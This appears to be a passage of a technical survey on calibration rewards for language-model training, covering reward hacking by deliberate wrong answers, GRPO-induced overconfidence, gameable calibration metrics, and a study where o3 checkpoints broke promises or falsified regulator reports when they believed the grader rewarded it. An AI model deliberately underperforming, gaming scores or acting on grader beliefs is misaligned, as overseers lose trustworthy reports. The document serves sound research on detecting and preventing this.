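The reward that Tan and colleagues call Brier-k is a bonus of 1 for correctness minus k times the Brier score. At zero confidence, a right answer gets 1 − k and a wrong one gets 0. If k is above 1, the wrong answer gets more, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. RLCR is Brier-1, so it is exactly at this limit. Log-1, the logarithmic score with a bonus of 1, is unsafe because a right answer's score falls to minus infinity as confidence approaches zero.

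Consider a model with a 30% chance of being right. Under Brier-2, if it tries and honestly states 30%, a right answer earns 1 − 2(0.7)² = 0.02 and a wrong one earns −2(0.3)² = −0.18. On average it expects

$$0.3\times0.02-0.7\times0.18=2(0.3)^2-0.3=-0.12.$$

If the model gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states zero confidence, it earns 0. This deliberate error is the better choice, even though the confidence score is proper. Under Brier-1, the honest attempt earns 0.3² = 0.09, so the model does better by trying.

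| Reward | Honest attempt with a 30% chance | Deliberate error at zero confidence | The error earns more when the chance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0 | never |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0 | never |
| Brier-2 | −0.12 | 0 | below 50% |
| Log-1 | −0.31 | 0 | below about 65% |
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | 0 | below 100% |

A model can also raise its expected reward by wasting only part of its ability. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being right when it tries. If it answered seriously half the time, wrote gibberish the other half and always stated 10% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, and its expected reward under Brier-2 would rise from −0.12 to −0.08.

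### Better calibration with fewer right answers

To see whether models learn such behavior, Tan and colleagues trained three small models under these rewards, with eight sampled responses per question. The prompt for Qwen 2.5 (3B) told the model that higher confidence would raise its score for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one, but did not give the formula. They used their own version of the modified HotpotQA, called HotpotQA-Modified, and labeled a question easy, medium or hard according to whether none, one or both of its useful sources were missing. These are the results for Qwen 2.5:

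| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | All questions | ECE | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 42.0% | 0.551 | 0.549 |
| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 41.7% | 0.064 | 0.204 |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 28.6% | 0.041 | 0.119 |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.005 | 0.000 |

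From Brier-1 downward, calibration improves with every row while the model gives fewer right answers. The model in the last row is almost perfectly calibrated because it is nearly always wrong and states a confidence near zero. Most of its remaining calibration error comes from the trainers converting a stated 0 into a confidence of about 0.5%.

The average Brier score doesn't reveal the problem either. The deliberate errors in the opening example made the average worse because they had 80% confidence, but an error at zero confidence adds no penalty. A third common measure, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, also improves, from 0.75 under Brier-1 to 0.97 under Log-1. Accuracy minus the average Brier score gives a more sensible ranking: 0.21 for Brier-1, 0.17 for Brier-2, 0.05 for Log-1 and zero for the Brier score alone.

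The model trained with Brier-2 gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions than one trained for correctness alone, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. The theory predicts this, because harder questions more often fall below the 50% break-even point. A trainer who watched only overall accuracy could miss the pattern if the model was improving on easy questions at the same time.

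The model mostly replaced the lost answers with refusals rather than falsehoods. In the last training batch, six of its eight responses to one question were versions of "Unknown" with confidence 0, and the other two gave an actual answer with confidences of 60 and 70. Another small model, Qwen 3 (4B), abstained on 6% of hard questions after training for correctness and on 53% after training with Brier-2, according to a judge model.

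Whether this is a failure depends on what the developer wants. The hard questions have neither of the useful sources, so "not enough information" is a reasonable reply and doesn't mislead anybody. But the grader counts it as wrong, and the user loses a guess that would have been right about one time in five. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should abstain here or give a guess with low confidence.

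### Where the incentive did not predict the behavior

Confidence reward hacking didn't appear everywhere the theory allows it. On the mathematics set BigMath, Qwen 2.5 got 67.1% right when rewarded with Brier-2 and 67.4% when rewarded only for correctness. Even on the hardest third of the problems, where it succeeded less than a third of the time, it kept trying to solve them. There was also little effect on unmodified HotpotQA. A third model, Gemma 4 (E2B), gave up on many questions under Brier-2 but few under Log-1, although Log-1 creates the stronger incentive to give up.

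A policy gradient can reinforce only responses the model already sometimes produces, so a model that rarely writes "Unknown" may never learn to write it, even when doing so would get a higher reward. This would fit the BigMath result, but Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause.

On DeepMath-103K, a harder mathematics set, accuracy instead fell to practically zero under both Brier-2 and Log-1, even on easy problems. Training for correctness had reached about 42% accuracy there, nearly the same as on HotpotQA-Modified, where the model gave up selectively. The behavior may differ because a model can easily notice a missing source but often can't tell which mathematics problems it will fail. If it sees a 42% chance of success on every problem, its best policy under Brier-2 is to give up on all of them.

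Bounding the logarithmic score removed the problem, as the theory predicts. When Tan and colleagues gave the bounded score a weight of about 0.19 and kept confidences above 0.5%, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified was 41.9%, compared with 42.0% when they rewarded only correctness.

Some runs failed for reasons other than deliberate errors. In some, Qwen 2.5 kept stating a confidence of about 10 out of 100 while its written analysis described the answer as well supported, probably because it treated the scale as 0 to 10. The researchers repeated these runs and reported the new ones. Two Llama models improved and then collapsed under both safe and unsafe rewards. Because the models were small and training was unstable, the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the collapse under the Brier score alone occurred in all three main models.

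### Combining many thresholds in one reward

Kalai and colleagues want an unsure model to abstain, while RLCR has it answer and state a low number. Mathematically, the two approaches are closely related. Imagine grading one answer under every threshold t from 0 to 1. A stated confidence of c counts as answering wherever t is below c and abstaining wherever t is above it. If the exam with threshold t has weight w(t), the total rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

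$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

With the weight 2(1 − t), these come to 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Equal weights give c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, a reward called the Brier-log hybrid. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable reward is a sum of this kind plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers.

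They credit the construction to two groups, led by Jiayun Wu and Sean Wu, that turned the penalty t/(1 − t) into training rewards. The approach is called *behavioral calibration* because the model should show its uncertainty through its behavior, answering or abstaining depending on how likely it is to be right.

The weights let a developer choose which confidence levels affect the score. If she puts no weight on thresholds below 50%, any confidence under 50% counts as abstaining and earns 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains nothing by overstating its confidence, and one with a 70% chance still does best by stating 70%.

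### Leaning toward overconfidence or underconfidence

A model in training seldom states exactly the right probability, so the cost of missing in each direction matters too. Tan and colleagues arrange non-hackable rewards on a spectrum according to this cost. Toward one end, claiming too much costs less than claiming too little, and toward the other end it costs more. For a model with a 70% chance of being right, these are the expected losses from a misstatement of 20 points:

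| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Overconfidence-4 belongs to a family of rewards that moves from Brier-1 to a correctness-only reward as its parameter grows. A matching underconfidence family moves from Brier-1 to the Brier-log hybrid.

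Trained models broadly followed the predicted order. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 points when the reward was for correctness only, 18 with Overconfidence-1000, 4 with Overconfidence-4 and 2 with Brier-1. With Underconfidence-4, its confidence was 4 points below its accuracy. The order wasn't exact, since the model was still overconfident by less than one point with the Brier-log hybrid, which is at the far end of the spectrum.

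Rewards nearer the cautious end can lower accuracy, even though none of these rewards favors deliberate errors. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen 2.5 reached 42% accuracy when rewarded for correctness only, 41% with Brier-1 and 26% with the Brier-log hybrid. Tan and colleagues suggest that an initially overconfident model can quickly raise its reward by producing low-confidence responses, which are less often right and so give it fewer correct solutions to learn from.

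The incentive to try is also very weak when the chance of success is low. An honest attempt with a 5% chance has an expected reward of 0.05 under correctness only, 0.0025 under Brier-1 and about 0.0013 under the Brier-log hybrid. Such small differences are easily lost in the noise of sampled rewards. This may explain why Qwen 3 still abstained often on hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified after training with Brier-1. It abstained 27% of the time before training, 25% after training with Brier-1 and 6% after training for correctness only. Accuracy was 18.9% with Brier-1 and 21.3% with correctness only.

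## How a group score becomes a reward for each response

The policy gradient needs a number for each response, but an aggregate score is one number for many responses. To reward a single response, the trainer calculates how much the aggregate score would change if the policy gave that response slightly more often.

### The derivative of the objective

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y to a prompt, and let F be the objective, which can be any smooth function of these probabilities. Changing the model's weights changes the probabilities, which in turn change F. If ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the weights, the chain rule gives

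$$\nabla F=\sum_y \frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi(y)}\,\nabla\pi(y)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

The second step uses the *score-function identity*, which states that ∇π(y) equals π(y) times ∇log π(y). ("Score" is a statistical term here and has nothing to do with marking answers.) The factor π(y) turns the last sum into an average over responses drawn from the policy. A trainer can therefore estimate it by sampling responses and multiplying the direction that makes each one more likely by

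$$R(y)=\frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi(y)}.$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient with R(y) as the reward. Kulkarni and colleagues derive their rewards for matching a target distribution this way. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so only differences between rewards matter.

If F is the average of a fixed score g(y), it equals the sum of π(y)g(y). Its derivative with respect to π(y) is g(y), so the reward for a response never changes. If F is not linear, the derivative depends on the current probabilities, so the reward for a response depends on the policy's other samples.

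The earlier example with two responses shows the difference. The model assigned A a 0.6 probability of being right and B a 0.4 probability, and the group scored 1 if at least one response was right. If a and b are the policy's probabilities of answering A and B, the objective is 0.6(1 − (1 − a)²) + 0.4(1 − (1 − b)²). Its derivatives are 1.2(1 − a) for A and 0.8(1 − b) for B. When the policy always answers A, another A gets a reward of 0, while a B would get 0.8. When it answers A 60% of the time, both get 0.48, and shifting probability between them no longer raises the objective.

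### Rewards that ignore the truth

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer A half the time and B half the time, and trains it to reduce half the squared distance between its current answer shares and this target. The reward for a response is then the target share of its answer minus the current share, which the trainer estimates from a group of responses. If six of eight responses say A, each A earns 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and each B earns 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. If only two of the eight say A, the signs reverse.

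This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", where answer A is Canberra and answer B is Sydney, the six correct responses earn less than the two wrong ones.

Kulkarni and colleagues also derive rewards from other measures of distance between distributions. The table shows the rewards their formulas give for the same target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence appears twice because its value depends on the order of the two distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric measure based on it.

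| Distance to reduce | A, when 6 of 8 say A | B, when 6 of 8 say A | A, when 7 of 8 say A | B, when 7 of 8 say A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared distance | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Kullback–Leibler, target first | −0.33 | +1.00 | −0.43 | +3.00 |
| Kullback–Leibler, policy first | −0.41 | +0.69 | −0.56 | +1.39 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.09 | +0.20 | −0.12 | +0.46 |

As B becomes rarer, its reward rises in every row, but much faster under the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the target first. GRPO can erase these differences between rows when it rescales the rewards. If a group contains only two different rewards, the rescaled values depend only on how many responses got each reward. With six As and two Bs, all four rows give −0.58 for A and +1.73 for B. The differences remain when there are more than two categories, or when the trainer adds a reward for correctness.

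### Dividing the credit within a set

Many aggregate scores apply to a set of n responses, and the objective is the expected score of a set. The derivative of this objective with respect to π(y) is n times the average score of the sets that contain y. A response therefore earns a high reward if it tends to appear in high-scoring sets, whether or not it is good by itself. Researchers estimate this average in several ways. For example, a score might count the different answers in a set, and a policy's four responses might be A, A, A and B.

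In what Hamid and colleagues call *set reinforcement learning*, every response in a set gets the same reward, which is the set's score minus the average score of sets for that prompt. Here all four responses are rewarded equally for the set's two different answers, although two of the As add nothing. Training favors B only because, over many sets, the ones that include B get higher scores. Giving every response the same reward makes the updates noisy, and the noise grows with the size of the set.

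In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead compute each response's *leave-one-out* contribution, the score of the whole set minus its score without that response. Removing one A still leaves two different answers, so each A earns 0. Removing B leaves only one, so B earns 1. Tang and colleagues prove that the average update is still correct. Because the score of the other responses doesn't depend on the one left out, subtracting it reduces noise without favoring any answer.

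*Poly-EPO* samples more responses than one set holds and forms many overlapping sets from them. The *marginal set advantage* of a response is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets. If the trainer forms pairs from the four responses, an A–A pair scores 1 and an A–B pair scores 2, and the average over all pairs is 1.5. Pairs with B average 2, and pairs with any given A average 1.33.

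| Method | Each A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, before subtracting an average | 2 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out contribution | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal set advantage, using pairs | −0.17 | +0.50 |

*Poly-EPO* proves that its estimate also gives the correct update on average, up to a constant factor. Hamid and colleagues define set reinforcement learning by its shared signal, so they exclude leave-one-out contributions from it. But both approaches give the same average update for a given set score, so the choice between them affects how noisy training is, not which behavior the score rewards.

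Tang and colleagues show that subtracting the group's average from leave-one-out contributions changes the objective, training the policy for sets with one response fewer. The same subtraction is harmless for ordinary rewards. In the earlier example with two responses, the objective becomes ordinary accuracy on a single response, so the best policy would go back from answering A 60% of the time to always answering A.

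### When a wrong response earns more than a right one

*Poly-EPO* scores a set of responses by multiplying the share that are right by the number of different reasoning strategies divided by the set's size. Suppose a policy gives four responses to a mathematics problem, and they are scored in sets of three. Three responses are right and use the same strategy, while the fourth is wrong and uses a different one. The set of three right responses scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, and each of the three sets with the wrong response scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. The average over all four sets is 0.417. A response's marginal set advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it minus this overall average, which gives +0.028 for the wrong response and −0.009 for each right one.

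*Poly-EPO* scores responses as a set, so a wrong response can share the credit for the right ones. This is intentional, because the method aims to keep a model exploring strategies that have not yet succeeded. If the trainer instead used a fixed novelty bonus, adding half of a novelty score between 0 and 1 to each response's reward for correctness, a wrong response could not earn an above-average reward once the model was right more than half the time.

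*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) takes this further. The model writes several attempts at a problem, then reads a set of them and writes a final response. The trainer checks only the final response, and each attempt earns the average result of the sets that include it. A wrong attempt can therefore earn a reward if it contains an idea that leads to a correct final response. This need not mislead users if they see only the final response, whereas in *Poly-EPO* a user might see any of the responses.

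### Errors from small groups

The reward depends on the policy's probabilities, but the trainer sees only a group of samples. If the reward is a curved function of an answer's share, its average over many groups differs from its value at the true share. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, estimate the size of this error. If q is the true share, h(q) the reward and K the number of responses in the group, the error is about

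$$\frac{q(1-q)}{2K}\,h''(q),$$

where h″ measures how sharply the reward curves. For a reward of ln q, this equals −(1 − q)/(2Kq). With 16 responses, an answer with a true share of 50% loses about 0.03, while one with a share of 10% loses about 0.28. Mohri and colleagues argue that this discourages rare answers and can make a policy settle on a few common ones too early.

Their formula treats the group as independent of the response that earns the reward. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that, in practice, a response also counts toward its own estimate. An answer with a true share of 1% that appears once among 16 responses gets an estimated share of 6.25%, so its logarithmic reward is too high. Estimating the share from the other 15 responses would avoid this, but the estimate would often be zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

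Mohri and colleagues show how to estimate a reward without bias if it is a polynomial in q. When six of eight responses answer A, for example, the trainer should estimate q² as the share of response pairs in which both answer A, which is 30/56 = 0.536, instead of 0.75² = 0.563. No exact method exists for the logarithm. The best possible error shrinks with the square of the group size, and a precomputed table of corrected values achieves this without extra computation during training.

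When every response in a group gives the same answer, the group provides no training signal. If the policy answers B only 2% of the time, about 72% of groups of 16 contain no B. Every response in such a group has the same distributional reward, so subtracting the group average leaves zero. Kulkarni and colleagues saw some runs almost lose a category that the target required, because the reward could not restore it.

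### GRPO's hidden objective

GRPO makes the reward for one response depend on the others by dividing by the group's spread, even though it looks like per-item training. With eight responses marked right or wrong, a right response gets 2.65 after this adjustment if it is the only right one, 1 if four are right, and 0.38 if seven are.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what this procedure maximizes. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. Ordinary policy gradient follows ∇p. A right/wrong mark has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so with large groups GRPO follows

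$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\bigl(2\arcsin\sqrt p\bigr).$$

GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over the questions, where p is the success rate on a question, rather than the average of p. The derivation ignores the effects of small groups and other details of the algorithm. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) reaches the same result and gives a general method. To maximize any function F of the success rate, a trainer multiplies the ordinary update by F′(p). This method also works for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The table shows how strongly several methods weight an improvement on a question at different success rates.

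| Method | Objective for each question | Weight at p = 1% | Weight at p = 50% | Weight at p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Training only on the right responses | about ln p | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| GRPO, dividing by the variance | about ln(p/(1 − p)) | 101 | 4 | 101 |

All four objectives are highest when the policy is always right, so none rewards a wrong answer to an individual question. They differ in which questions they weight most heavily when the policy can't get them all right. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the others to plain accuracy.

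### How a proper score produced overconfidence

The division does more harm when a model forecasts chance events. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded them with the logarithmic score, a proper per-item score. The trainer scored every response in a group against the question's one observed outcome.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the responses in a group say 70% while the other half say 71%. If the event happens, the 71% responses score higher by 0.014. If it doesn't, they score lower by 0.034. On average they score slightly worse, as they should. GRPO then rescales the rewards so that the better half of the group gets +1 and the worse half gets −1, however small the difference. The 71% responses now get +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, for an average of +0.4. Training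 therefore raises the forecast to 71%, then by the same logic to 72%, and so on toward certainty.

Bereket and Leskovec attribute the effect to the spread of the rewards. When a policy leans toward "yes", its scores are more spread out if the outcome is "no", so dividing by the spread shrinks the penalties for leaning too far. Their approximate formula implies that, when the forecasts in a group are close together, the average push on the forecast is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the true probability. The push doesn't depend on the current forecast, so it doesn't stop when the forecast reaches p. Absolute error creates the same incentive to claim certainty.

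They first tested this on a minimal model with artificial data. The data consisted of 10,000 questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" outcomes. The model could forecast any whole percentage from 1 to 99. GRPO drove its forecasts to 1% for categories with a "yes" rate below 50% and to 99% for the rest.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on results from gene-editing experiments. The model had to state the probability that reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The comparison included two methods that don't divide by the spread of the group's rewards: RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses, and PPO, which uses a second model to predict the usual reward.

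| Training method | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here measures only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, so it hardly reveals the overconfidence. The problem showed in the reward on held-out questions, which started to fall early in the GRPO run. Stopping when that reward peaked would have limited the overconfidence, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the forecasts would end up. They trained only with the logarithmic score, but they also calculated the rewards GRPO would assign with the Brier score and found a similar bias toward overconfidence.

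Making honest forecasts the best ones therefore requires both a proper score and an update rule that preserves the differences between scores. Leaving out one division preserved those differences without lowering accuracy.

### A test for aggregate objectives

An aggregate objective F rewards dishonesty if some change to the honest policy would raise F while making individual reports less honest.

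The derivative provides a quick first check. A score fails if a dishonest response would earn more than the honest one at the honest policy, because making the dishonest response slightly more common would then raise F. Plain accuracy passes, since no answer earns more than the one most likely to be right. The score that rewards at least one right response out of two fails, because B would earn 0.8 and A nothing when the policy always answers A. The half-and-half target passes if A and B are equally good answers, but it fails for the capital of Australia, where B would earn +0.5 and A −0.5.

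This check covers only small changes to the answers for one prompt. A score that pools many prompts may also reward a coordinated change, even if no part of it would help alone. But a policy can't make every change that would raise F. Its independent samples can't take turns, and it can't react to outcomes it hasn't seen or learn from a response it never produces.

A policy can fail the test without intending to deceive. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can act in ways that consistently earn high reward without reasoning about the reward or even representing it internally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult software tests out of habit.

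### When honesty depends on beliefs about the grader

Some models do take the grader into account. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model looks the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers needed cases where the grader rewards something else to tell them apart.

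They did this by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what leadership prefers, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The two preferences had to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might infer that users like it too.

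Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
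|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint kept its promise far more often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model suffers bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four checkpoints and 14 kinds of coding task, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The increase was clear on some tasks but small or uncertain on others. When two parties other than the grader disagreed, the model's preference between them changed much less. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general.

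The method was checked on models with known tendencies. An open model that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Models trained to please OpenAI's leadership or the grader showed the expected preference on all four kinds of task, but a model trained to please users did so clearly on only one. The invented documents may also have had side effects. At the early checkpoint, both versions lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent.

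The study did not vary whether the grader scored responses individually or as a group, so it doesn't show how models react to aggregate scores. It does suggest a second way such scores could affect honesty. Ordinary training can reinforce a high-scoring pattern of wrong answers only after the model produces it by chance, but a reward-seeking model that learned how the grader combines its answers could try the pattern deliberately.

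## Scoring by calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reported in the earlier experiments has a simple formula. Sort T answers by stated confidence. If n_c of them have confidence c, and a share p̂_c of those is right, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{c}\frac{n_c}{T}\,\lvert \hat p_c-c\rvert .$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 26 (65%) right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

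Errors within a group offset each other before the formula takes the absolute value. A stated confidence of 90% is 10 points too low for a right answer and 90 points too high for a wrong one, so nine right answers cancel out one wrong answer.

A model that distinguishes 71% from 72% may use each value only a few times. Researchers therefore usually group similar confidences into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

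During training, ECE can improve without any change in the model's stated confidences. If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns of this effect and reports a version of ECE that counts only the overconfident bins, but in this example that version falls by the same amount.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

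The Brier score includes calibration, but it also measures something that ECE leaves out. Among the answers with confidence c, the average squared gap is (c − p̂_c)² + p̂_c(1 − p̂_c), by the same algebra as for a single forecast. Averaging over all confidence levels, and writing p̄ for overall accuracy, gives

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_c\frac{n_c}{T}(c-\hat p_c)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_c\frac{n_c}{T}(\hat p_c-\bar p)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

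The calibration term is a squared version of ECE. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, so it is high when the confidences separate likely successes from likely failures. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 50% chance on each of 50 others, and its results match these chances exactly.

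| Stated confidences | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100% and 40% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Always reporting 70% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The model in the last row has the worst ECE because its high confidences are too high and its low ones too low. Its reports are still more useful than a constant 70%, and it has a better Brier score.

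Some researchers therefore report ECE together with other measures. *CALIBER* (2026) adds the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, since a model can be calibrated on average even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) train a language model using a second model's estimates of whether the first model's answers are right. They report the ECE of those estimates but compare methods by proper scores, because a constant forecast can reach an ECE of zero.

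*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes using ECE as a limit instead of a reward. The trainer would measure ECE on held-out factual questions at each checkpoint and keep it from rising more than a set amount above the starting model's. A model below the limit gains nothing by lowering its ECE further, but a model above the limit could get back below it by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

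### Reporting the average

Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every report with the average of the reports never increases ECE, whatever the outcomes, so a forecaster can do this without any information about them. The same holds for binned ECE and several smoother measures. When every report is the same, overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others before the formula takes the absolute value. In the last row of the table, replacing 100% and 40% with their average of 70% lowers ECE from 0.10 to zero.

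### Too few answers at each confidence level

An honest forecaster can have a large ECE on a finite sample even if her probabilities are exactly right. Hartline and colleagues describe events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If she reports these probabilities exactly, no two reports are equal, so each event forms its own group. The observed frequency in each group is 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from the report. Her ECE is therefore at least 1/3, and about 0.48 on average, no matter how many events she forecasts.

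A forecaster who always says 50% has only one group, so her error is just the sampling noise in the overall frequency, or about 0.04 with 100 events. If she always says 55%, which is slightly wrong, her error is still only about 0.06.

Binning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, consider events whose probabilities are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. With 1,000 events and ten bins, an honest forecaster has about 100 events in each bin and an expected error of about 0.03. A forecaster who always says 50% puts all 1,000 events in one bin and has an expected error of about 0.01.

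The number of bins can reverse a ranking of models. Lu and colleagues trained a small image classifier 40 times on different amounts of data and compared snapshots of it. With 2,000 bins, ECE had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the share of misclassified images. With five bins, the correlation was −0.28, so the more accurate classifiers tended to look worse calibrated.

### Correcting earlier errors

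A strategic forecaster can score better than an honest one even without events whose outcomes she already knows, which she used to offset her errors in the earlier coin example. Haghtalab and colleagues study *smooth calibration error*, which replaces the separate groups with weights that change gradually with the forecast. They prove that if events are independent and none is close to certain, an honest forecaster's total error over T events grows at least as fast as √T. A strategic forecaster can keep hers to a power of log T, which grows far more slowly.

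A forecaster can even become calibrated without knowing anything about the events. Haghtalab and colleagues credit Foster and Vohra with the first proof, published in 1998. In their method, the forecaster tracks where her past forecasts were miscalibrated and uses this to choose new ones, partly at random. Over T forecasts, her expected ECE shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/3), even against an opponent who sees all earlier forecasts and outcomes before choosing the next outcome. A calibrated record over a long sequence is therefore no evidence that a forecaster can tell one event from another.

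### Exaggerating uncertainty

Some researchers judge forecasts by what happens to people who act on them. *U-calibration error* is how much more someone loses by trusting the forecasts than by acting on the best single constant forecast, measured on the decision problem where this difference is largest. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* shows that this measure rewards *hedging*, or reporting more uncertainty than one has.

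For example, suppose the chance of rain is 25% on half of all days and 75% on the other half. Ann takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 26%. With honest forecasts, she leaves it at home on the 25% days. If it happens to rain on 28% of those days, she would have done better with a constant forecast of 50%, because she would have taken the umbrella every day. U-calibration error counts that difference.

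A forecaster who announces 40% and 60% avoids this penalty, because Ann now takes her umbrella every day. But the hedging hurts Ben, who wants an umbrella only when the chance of rain exceeds 35% and now carries one needlessly on the 25% days. The measure doesn't count his loss, because he would have done no better with a constant forecast.

### Repairs for sequences

A useful calibration measure should be *complete*, meaning the measured error shrinks to zero for a calibrated forecaster as the sample grows, and *sound*, meaning the error does not shrink to zero for a miscalibrated one. The Brier score is truthful but not complete. A forecaster who says 50% for a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score stays at 0.25 however often the coin is flipped.

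Haghtalab and colleagues fix smooth calibration error by *subsampling*. The scorer includes each forecast with probability one half, computes the error on the included forecasts, and averages this error over all possible selections. The forecaster then can't be sure that an earlier error and a later forecast meant to offset it will both count.

In the coin example, each block has a coin flip, a certain "no" and a certain "yes". If an honest forecaster's 50% report counts, it adds an error of ½ in one direction or the other. If it doesn't count, the block adds nothing. The strategic forecaster makes a second 50% report with the opposite error. The two errors cancel if both reports count, but half the time only one counts, leaving an error of ½. Her errors then have the same distribution as the honest forecaster's, so the second report gains her nothing. In general, Haghtalab and colleagues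 prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible one, so some strategic reports may still lower the expected error a little.

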